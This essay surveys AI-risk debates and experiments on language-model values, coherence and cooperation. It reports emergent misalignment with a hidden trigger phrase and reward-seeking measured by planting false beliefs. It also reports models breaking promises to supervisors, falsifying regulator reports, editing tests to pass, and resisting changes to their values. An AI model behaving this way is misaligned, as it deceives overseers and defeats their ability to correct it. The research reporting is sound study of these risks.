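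In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, Jaiswal (2025) explains that Gebru and Torres drew on the movements' own writings, investigative reporting on their finances, and histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. Gebru and Torres describe a first wave of eugenics, which began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, and a second in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within one generation. They place the TESCREAL movements in the second wave.

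They give some specific evidence. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, the biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. On the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, leading members ranked races by intelligence. In 2002 Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children, among the risks to humanity's future. The Centre for Effective Altruism later tested a scoring system for people that deducted points for an IQ of 100.

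These documents show that the movements share people and some ugly ideas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, for instance, were both active Extropians in the 1990s. The documents are weaker evidence of what most members believe now. A woman who wants gene therapy for her own heart disease is also doing something very different from a state that sterilises its citizens, even if both talk of improving human beings.

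Gebru and Torres also argue that hopes of utopia and fears of extinction are "two sides of the same coin". Jaiswal recounts that the same people often both warn that AGI could destroy humanity and insist that the benefits justify building it. Both the hope and the fear make AGI seem the most important project in history. The fear also lets a company present itself as a safety organisation while it builds unsafe products and gathers power. Gebru and Torres say that the race to build AGI uses up resources and harms workers and users, and that marginalised groups suffer most.

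Their argument about testing does not depend on this history. In the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety. An engineer can test a bridge by loading it beyond the heaviest traffic it will carry, but nobody can list everything people will ask a general AI to do. Testers can still look for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, so the argument is better as a warning against declaring a general system safe than as proof that testing is useless.

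The claim that these ideas drive the race has some support. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* profile of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In 2007, 14 years before he co-founded the company, Amodei was telling a friend about Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Torres, now a fierce critic of the field, had read the book about a year earlier, embraced the singularity and later worked as a research assistant on the sequel, before rejecting the outlook entirely.

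In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker describes a similar outlook among technology billionaires as an ideology of technological salvation. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, borrows the term to explain why AI companies build agents that work unsupervised on long tasks. He thinks the companies could stop building these agents and lose almost none of their expected revenue, so he guesses that they are really hoping to create a superintelligence. But OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on such agents, so the company has a practical reason to build them regardless of its beliefs.

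### Hendrycks on utilitarians at AI companies

Hendrycks criticises the same circles, although he shares their fear of extinction. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that total utilitarianism, which seeks to maximise the total wellbeing of all beings that can feel, could lead AI developers to accept the end of humanity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of resources gives a person 1 unit of wellbeing and a sentient AI 1,000. If people receive a share x of everything, total wellbeing is

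x + 1,000 × (1 − x) = 1,000 − 999x

which is greatest when people get nothing. Hendrycks cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that considers a compromise in which people keep 0.01%. This would cost only about one ten-thousandth of the total. But he doubts that utilitarians will be able to arrange the future so neatly. By the same sums, a gamble with an even chance of blissful AIs or no one at all is worth 500, while a safe future with only people in it is worth 1.

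He pairs these utilitarians with "accelerationists", who want to maximise intelligence and energy use rather than wellbeing. They largely accept Hendrycks's forecast that natural selection favours AIs over humans, but welcome it. The AI researcher Richard Sutton, for example, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist.

Hendrycks is less convincing about how common such views are. He relies on estimates by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and about 5% because AIs would be fitter. Hendrycks also lists friendships and marriages between Anthropic's staff and founders of Effective Altruism, but these relationships are poor evidence of anyone's moral philosophy. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

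His alternative is Eigenism, which weights each being's wellbeing by how closely that being is connected to the person deciding. If an AI has a weight of 0.0005 and a person a weight of 1, 1,000 units of wellbeing for the AI count as only 0.5, and the person keeps the resources. If the AI could gain 10,000 units from them, those units would count as 5 and the AI would get the resources. Low weights therefore raise the benefit an AI needs before it gets the resources, but in this simple version they do not rule out the conclusion Hendrycks fears.

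Effective altruists answered him in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion. One objected that he treats impartiality as wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, as a slave owner might have. Another noted that, by the figures in the paper proposing Eigenism, the family dog has about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. A third pointed out that even someone who wanted happy AIs to inherit the world would first have to solve the alignment problem, since a misaligned AI would pursue something other than wellbeing.

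However, *The standard case for delaying AI*, another forum post, does make the inference that Hendrycks attacks. It argues that a consistent longtermist utilitarian has no inherent preference for a human future over an AI one, though it still holds that extinction would be terrible.

### Replies to the TESCREAL charge

The sociologist James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh wrote a reply called *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They say the acronym reduces a complicated set of philosophies to a single reactionary one, supposedly promoted by a Silicon Valley elite, and so excuses lazy scholarship. They want the left to correct the flaws of these philosophies and develop its own liberating futurism. Hughes and Sennesh made the case again in *Are We Living in Fast Times*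 (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast, where they also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

Hughes's politics are good evidence against treating transhumanism as inherently right-wing. The accusation of conspiracy thinking is less fair, because Gebru and Torres say that many people working on AGI do not hold these views and may not know how close they are to them. An idea can spread through shared founders, funders and forums without a conspiracy. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks the more useful question of whether the label is informative. The label helps a historian trace who influenced whom, but it is a poor guide to what a particular person thinks. For example, Hendrycks and the utilitarians he attacks belong to overlapping communities but disagree about whether it would be acceptable for AIs to replace people.

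*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces Gebru and Torres's language about millenarianism to arguments among theologians in the early and middle twentieth century. If religious ancestry discredited an idea, it would discredit their criticism as well as the idea of the singularity.

### A claim's origin and its truth

Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical idea of correlation. Scientists use correlation every day, including to expose bad research about race, and its origin is no reason to stop. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy.

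The origins of a belief matter when people accept it on someone else's word. Suppose one well-informed person's endorsement doubles the odds that a forecast is true. Ten people who reached the forecast independently would multiply the odds by 2^10 = 1,024, but ten who all took it from the same book would only double them. Gebru and Torres's history is therefore a good reason to discount agreement among people who learned about AI from the same few writers.

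This criticism does not weaken an argument that readers can check for themselves. Tarsney's agent takes the door with more drinks two thirds of the time, whoever does the calculation. Bostrom's time among the Extropians has no bearing on the orthogonality thesis, which a critic could refute only by showing that high intelligence rules out certain goals.

The argument from evolution also needs an answer from biology, and Lanier pointed to one. He doubted that evolution tends towards greater complexity, citing the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who held that life mainly becomes more diverse. Gould reasoned that life began near the minimum possible complexity, so it had far more room to become more complex than to become simpler. For example, suppose 1,000 lineages start at this minimum and each moves one step up or down at random, except that a lineage at the minimum can only move up. After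 100 steps, about three quarters would still be within ten steps of the minimum, while the most complex would typically be more than 30 steps above it. An observer in that lineage might mistake this chance result for progress. This objection seriously weakens Smart's claims about progress, and it doesn't depend on comparing the singularity to a religion.

Researchers can still use a history of ideas to decide where to look for mistakes. Gebru and Torres describe an obsession with IQ, which is a reason to ask whether forecasters too readily treat intelligence as a single quantity that machines have more or less of. OpenAI's agents are good at checking training runs and bad at writing some kinds of code, which suggests that forecasters do. The history of funding can explain why some questions receive more money than others, and why harm to the people who label training data gets less attention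 than the fate of distant galaxies.

The same scrutiny applies to every forecast. Smart's confidence that complexity leads to ethics resembles faith in providence. The claim that nobody can know a superintelligence's mind resembles the theological view that people can say only what God is not. Fear of extinction resembles fear of the Last Judgement. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the fear of extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

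Ball's charge conflicts with the dates, since Good was already worrying in 1965 about how to control an ultraintelligent machine. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and extends well beyond the companies, but weaker evidence that it is justified. Alexander's point about the leaders also supports part of Gebru and Torres's account, because it suggests that beliefs about superintelligence came before the businesses.

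What developers believe about the singularity can also affect how AI turns out, because they choose what to build and which behaviour to reward. If they think AIs will inevitably replace people, they have less reason to try to prevent it. In 2000, Lanier similarly warned that treating technology as autonomous was a self-fulfilling prophecy.

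## Experiments on the values of single models

The behavior developers reward can shape an AI's values only if training gives the AI something like values. Philosophers used to discuss this with imaginary machines whose goal was to make paperclips or calculate digits of pi, but researchers can now ask a real model thousands of questions, change its training and ask again. Many of their experiments measure coherence, the degree to which a model's choices fit one consistent set of preferences. A superintelligence would need to be highly coherent to pursue one goal for centuries. An incoherent one could still do enormous damage, but nobody could predict the damage by working out its goals.

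### Choices that fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two possible events they would prefer. The pairs came from a list of 500 events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

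They then tried to give every event a score, or utility, so that the model would usually choose the event with the higher score. Since models sometimes change their answers, each event x had an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the score fluctuates. The predicted chance of choosing x over y was

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose the parrot has an average score of 1, the property right has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The better such scores predict a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

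The fit improved steadily as models became larger and more capable, and so did other signs of coherence. A model contradicts itself if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would form such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models' answers did so in fewer than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest score more than 60% of the time.

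The scores of different models also grew more alike as the models became more capable, which is the most direct evidence so far that the values of AI systems converge. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much the same text. If so, their agreement is weak evidence of what values intelligence alone would produce. Testing this explanation would require capable models trained on very different text.

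Some of the values were unattractive. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, which is consistent with Bostrom's argument about goal preservation. But they were less attracted to gaining power by force, which is not what we would expect of a ruthless planner. Neither result shows what a model would do with real power, because the models were only choosing between sentences and their choices had no consequences. A model also had to choose even if it had no preference.

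### Grading the same choice up and down

It is fairly easy to fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices, but harder for a model to keep its preferences consistent when the options change slightly. For example, someone who prefers a modest pay rise to a new bicycle should also prefer a large pay rise to the bicycle.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested models in this way in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 146 events from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a "ladder" of seven steps. GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps, leaving 100 ladders. Each model then chose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair. Each combination of a ladder and a statement was one test, so each model took 3,000 tests. A model passed a test if it never chose a better version less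 often than a worse one.

Across 16 set-ups, the models passed only 59.5% of the time on average. Ajayi and colleagues tested several reasoning models with the reasoning switched off and on:

| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
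| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest version with reasoning did better than either of the larger versions without it, and the middle version beat the largest both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped models outside that family only a little, and GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Llama 3.1, an old model with 8 billion parameters, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than the full GPT-5.4 did with it.

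Much of the disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues comes from the scoring. A ladder has six steps up, and one slip anywhere fails the whole ladder. If a model got each step right 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass

0.92⁶ ≈ 61%

of its ladders. So a pass rate near 60% is compatible with preferences that mostly point the right way. By a gentler measure, which asks how closely a curve that never falls can match the model's choices, the fit averaged 0.93 out of 1. When the researchers asked models to compare two versions of the same event directly, the models picked the better one 97% of the time.

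The slips still matter, because a model contradicts itself if it prefers a large pay rise to a modest one but chooses the modest one over a bicycle more often than it chooses the large one over a bicycle. Mazeika and colleagues found a rough ranking that holds across very different events, whereas Ajayi and colleagues found that the ranking becomes unreliable when the options are close together. A rough ranking may be enough to predict that a model will prefer peace to war, but it would be less useful for predicting which of two similar peace treaties the model would choose.

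Another limitation of the ladder test is that a model can do well by ignoring the differences between versions, since it passes if its choices stay flat from the bottom of the ladder to the top. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its average choices were notably flat. With reasoning on, it showed a reliable upward trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any model.

The two studies also compared different ranges of models. Small models today often learn from the outputs of larger ones, a process called distillation, so a small model may inherit consistency it could not have acquired alone. Size is therefore a poor guide to how much training contributed to a model's answers. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation might even make values more coherent, but they did not test this.

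Models were least consistent about personal freedom and religion, and most consistent about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues think the models may be reproducing disagreements in human writing. Their explanation is plausible, but only one ladder concerned religion and three concerned personal freedom, which is too few to say much about either.

### Consistent and erratic mistakes

Choosing between two sentences takes a model very little time, but an agent that wanted to take over a company, or run one honestly, would have to pursue the same goal through thousands of actions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that fail at longer tasks do so by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

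They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far its individual answers scatter around their average. The erratic share of the error is then

variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10 and each of three imaginary models answers twice:

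| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Erratic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 10 and 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 8 and 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The model that answers 8 and 12 makes the smallest error, but all of its error is erratic. The erratic share of a model's error can therefore rise even as the model improves, if its consistent mistakes shrink faster than its erratic ones.

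Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They adapted the formula to each kind of task. For software repairs, they recorded which of the program's tests each attempt passed.

The erratic share rose with the length of the reasoning in every setting measured. This could be because harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual for that question were much more erratic than those with less, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions than usual.

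Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes, and on easy questions a smaller share of those mistakes was erratic. On the hardest questions the erratic share stayed about the same or rose, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it.

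This evidence counts against the idea that greater capability automatically makes an AI pursue one goal relentlessly. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents. This unpredictability would differ from Vinge's, because people might fully understand an AI's goal and still be unable to predict its next mistake.

But most of the tasks had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that their rewards were well specified. They write that consistent error could come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. The experiments also measured the results of a model's work rather than its goals, and a model with a stable goal could still produce varied results.

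Averaging the answers of E independent attempts can also reduce random errors. It divides the variance by E, so eight attempts would lower the variance of the third model in the table from 4 to 0.5. This works well for exam questions. An agent can't average emails it has already sent to a customer, but it could draft eight and choose one to send.

The finding about long reasoning is consistent with the gains that Ajayi and colleagues saw in GPT-5.4, because allowing a model to reason is different from observing that it reasoned for an unusually long time. Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning allowances slightly reduced the erratic share for every model they tested except Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of reasoning may simply mean that the model is not making progress.

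### Models that rewrite their own instructions

An agent with coherent values might have different ones after it modifies itself. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt. It drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted or discarded it. The model could stop at any point, and runs normally ended after 20 rewrites.

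Each model worked under three sets of orders. One gave it no goal, another asked it to make itself happier, and another asked it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. With three runs for each combination, there were 54 in all. Stroganov says a run "converged" if the model declared itself finished, which is a much weaker result than different systems coming to hold the same values. The numbers of runs that ended this way were:

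| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

The models behaved very differently. Sonnet once cut its instructions to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Gemini, looking for happiness, took on the role of a Weaver. It then decided that a tapestry was dead because it could not grow, and became a Gardener instead. Later versions found fault with the Gardener too.

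Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first draft. No model wrote itself a value that favoured deception or the pursuit of power. But 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of four themes (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) in a later draft, though some of these losses were only changes of wording. The value words in two prompts overlapped somewhat more when the same model wrote both (0.59 on average) than when different models did (0.48).

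Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 rewrites. The model kept the shared values and praised its own progress, but it was mostly replacing one grand adjective with another. For each of 20 GPT-4o rewrites, the judge compared answers written before and after the rewrite without knowing which was which, and it never reliably preferred either version. GPT-5.1's rewrites made its answers worse in eight comparisons and better in three. The models that wrote the prompts also judged the answers, so these comparisons show whether a model could notice its own improvements, but don't measure improvement by any outside standard.

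With only three runs per condition, one different result would change a model's rate by 33 percentage points. More importantly, the models could change only their instructions. The parameters adjusted in training stayed the same, including whatever made the model favour honesty when it started with a blank page. The models' values may have lasted because most of them were stored in those parameters, which the models could not change.

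### Training that spreads

Developers can change the parameters themselves, and a small change can affect much more of a model's behavior than they intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in *Nature*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with security holes, without a warning. None of the examples concerned politics, crime or the future of AI.

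The researchers then asked the model a set of selected questions on unrelated subjects. About 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise badly misaligned, and some said that AIs should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training examples so that the user asked for unsafe code to teach a security class, although the code was the same. The model had apparently learned something broader from the original examples than how to write unsafe code, perhaps what sort of assistant would deceive its users.

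In another version, the model learned to write unsafe code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It then gave bad answers to other questions mainly when they included that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have thought the model safe. These experiments show that good values absorbed from human writing can be fragile. But the researchers chose questions that brought out the effect, most answers were still acceptable, and the effect was weaker in other models. Offensive opinions in a conversation are also weaker evidence of a lasting goal than a harmful plan carried out over several weeks.

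Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to almost nothing in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to act, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

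More direct training was less successful. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on cases that closely resembled the test, it scored better on the test but no better in separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test would have seen an improvement from either kind of training. The study is encouraging about what value training can do, but one company conducted it on its own older models, and the models had nothing real to gain in the fictional dilemmas.

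### Learning to please the grader

A model can do well on a test of values because it holds those values or because it has worked out what the tester wants. Researchers call the second habit reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates it from reward-hacking, which is earning a high score by doing something the designers did not intend. A program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A model that could cheat on a coding test but solves the problem properly because it suspects the grader would notice is reward-seeking without reward-hacking, and its behaviour looks perfect.

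To detect such a model, researchers have to create cases where the grader favors one thing and the developer wants another. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by giving a model false beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts which stated, for example, that OpenAI's automatic grader favors single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones. They trained another copy on documents that said the reverse. If the first copy writes single quotation marks and the second writes double ones, each is following the grader.

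They applied the method to four stages of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, in a run without safety training. The documents described conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leaders or invented European laws. Across 14 kinds of coding task, later stages sided more with the grader. In conflicts between two of the other parties, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training, so it had not just become more obedient to everyone.

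Another experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. Others had learned the opposite. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
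|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. Its honesty depended mainly on the reward it expected. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

Training two models to cheat also made them follow the grader's supposed preference more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained the models on coding tasks that they learned to pass by editing the tests. Switching the grader's supposed preference changed gpt-oss-120b's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, up from 33 before the training. For Kimi K2.5, the figure rose from 2 to 15.

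The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. OpenAI had also left out the safety training that a released model receives. In December, vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result can be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it did not adopt the planted beliefs. Reinforcement learning appears able to produce reward-seeking, but nobody yet knows how often it does.

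Theory suggests that varied training favors reward-seeking, the habit of asking what the grader wants. If 1,000 exercises all involve one kind of puzzle, a trick that suits that puzzle gets up to 1,000 rounds of practice, and so does reward-seeking. If the exercises instead cover 100 kinds of puzzle, each special trick gets about 10 rounds, while reward-seeking still gets up to 1,000. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominate even when the AI is very unlikely to think about rewards at the start.

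Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking. The prediction does not specify how strong the effect will be in any particular model.

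This complicates the remedy that helped in CoinRun, which was to vary the training until pursuing the wrong goal no longer earned the reward. A reward-seeking language model would adapt to each new task and earn the full reward, so its developers would see no errors to correct.

Reward-seeking also casts doubt on the other experiments. A model that prefers peaceful outcomes in a questionnaire, or writes "honesty" into its own instructions, may be giving the answer it expects a grader to like. Højmark and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 recognise that a conflict between grader and user was a test, and side with the user. They therefore planted beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's wishes in the question.

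If many companies' models learned to please graders, they would share a strategy but not necessarily a way of treating people, because one company's grader might reward keeping promises and another's might reward closing a sale. A model might also please its grader only to achieve something else, such as avoiding retraining. It would then have no reason to continue once nobody could retrain it.

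## Experiments on cooperation between models

In these experiments, a model plays a game in which each player's score depends partly on the other's choice. Researchers can then see whether the model cooperates when defecting would earn more points, which they can't observe when a model answers a questionnaire alone. The other player is usually another model or a simple program, so these experiments are better evidence about how AIs treat each other than about how they treat people.

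### Similar skill, different cooperation

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the broadest comparison so far. 25 models from seven developers made 826,990 decisions across 38 standard games from economics. Each prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and both players' previous moves. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" would not influence the choice.

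The models were about equally skilled. Some games tested strategic depth, the ability to work out what others will do. In one, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50 and the best answer is 33. If the others have worked that out too, the best answer is 22, and so on down to zero. Scores ran from 0.54 to 0.90 for strategic depth and from 0.62 to 0.85 for coordination, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices.

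Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These figures pool ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three in which players pay into a common fund. Cooperation varied far more between models than skill did. The standard deviation divided by the mean was about 0.5 for cooperation, compared with 0.11 for strategic depth and 0.06 for coordination. The coordination figure slightly understates how much models differed, because two players who choose at random between two options match half the time, so no model was likely to score near zero.

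People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas, close to the models' average of 39%. However, the models usually played ten rounds with the same partner, which gave them more reason to cooperate.

Affonso emphasises opposite trends at two developers. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. Grouping the models by size gives a less tidy result:

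| Series | First tested | Next | Latest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3% | GPT-4.1: 38.5% | GPT-5: 6.3% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1: 53.7% | GPT-5.3: 23.0% | GPT-5.4: 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5: 28.5% | Gemini 3: 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3: 56.2% | Gemini 3.1: 35.7% | |

Cooperation fell steeply across OpenAI's models, even among those of similar size, but GPT-5.4 reversed most of the decline. Google's models had been growing more cooperative, but cooperation fell with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A customer who had tested one version would have had little idea how cooperative the next would be.

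According to Affonso, a model's developer predicted its cooperativeness better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Affonso suggests that models acquire similar skill from the mathematics and logic in the text they are all trained on, while each developer's later training shapes how cooperative they are. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose four larger models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. The pattern is much weaker among other developers, and OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. Affonso also compared the reasoning that models wrote during play. Models from the same developer resembled one another more than they resembled other developers' models, but only when the analysis included Anthropic.

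Some of the differences also come from the choice of opponents. The nine largest models played only against fixed programs, while the smaller ones also played each other and met more defection. Partners of the small Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 50% of rounds, and partners of Opus 4.6 in about 72%. Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 5.1% of the time after a defection. With partners as cooperative as those of Opus, it would have cooperated about

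0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1% ≈ 51%

of the time, up from 37% by the same sum with its actual partners. So nicer partners might explain nearly half of the 32-point gap between the two models, although some partners were nicer to Opus because Opus had cooperated first.

Even so, Affonso's study is good evidence against the hope that AIs will all become cooperative as they get better at strategy. With a cooperative partner, some models cooperated nearly always, while others of similar skill hardly ever did. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' stated preferences grow more alike as they become more capable, but this evidently doesn't extend to how they play. Affonso compared finished models without varying their training, so the study cannot show which part of a developer's training caused the difference.

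### The last round

Affonso's prompts said how many rounds there would be, so a model that cooperated in round ten gave up points and could expect nothing in return from its partner. People in such experiments typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round. The models differed enormously:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
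| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost equally cooperative in round nine. In round ten, the last, Gemini never cooperated, while Opus still did so more than half the time. Gemini seems to have cooperated to keep its partner cooperating. Trust and reputation often came up in the Gemini 3 models' written reasoning until round nine, when the focus shifted to defection. Opus may instead value cooperation for its own sake. The difference matters for any AI that becomes too strong to punish, because its partners could not retaliate after any round, just as they can't after the last one.

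Affonso cautions that the Claude models may not have reasoned backward from the end of the game. They could surely have done so in round ten, where it only requires noticing that there is no round eleven, but a model that can reason this way may still not do so.

Imitation could also explain the result. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. This is close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. A program of a few lines can play tit-for-tat without valuing anything, and it will cooperate in round ten whenever its partner cooperated in round nine. A model might also cooperate because it expects a grader to approve. The last-round test therefore rules out the hope of a reward later in the game, but it doesn't identify the model's actual motive. The figure for Opus also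 comes from only 72 games.

### Cooperation by default

A more recent experiment suggests that some models cooperate out of habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left; otherwise, a disaster wiped out everyone's savings with probability p.

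If all six pay an equal share of the target, each ends up with 20. If nobody pays, each can expect 40 × (1 − p). Paying is therefore better for the group only when

40 × (1 − p) < 20, so p > 0.5

Huynh and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in groups of six copies of the same model. Four of the five paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero, which neither selfishness nor concern for the group can explain, because paying then cost them money and helped nobody. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy would earn more, but they kept paying the same amount. After the researchers told the models that only their own cash mattered, most paid less at zero risk, but only Luna changed from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk.

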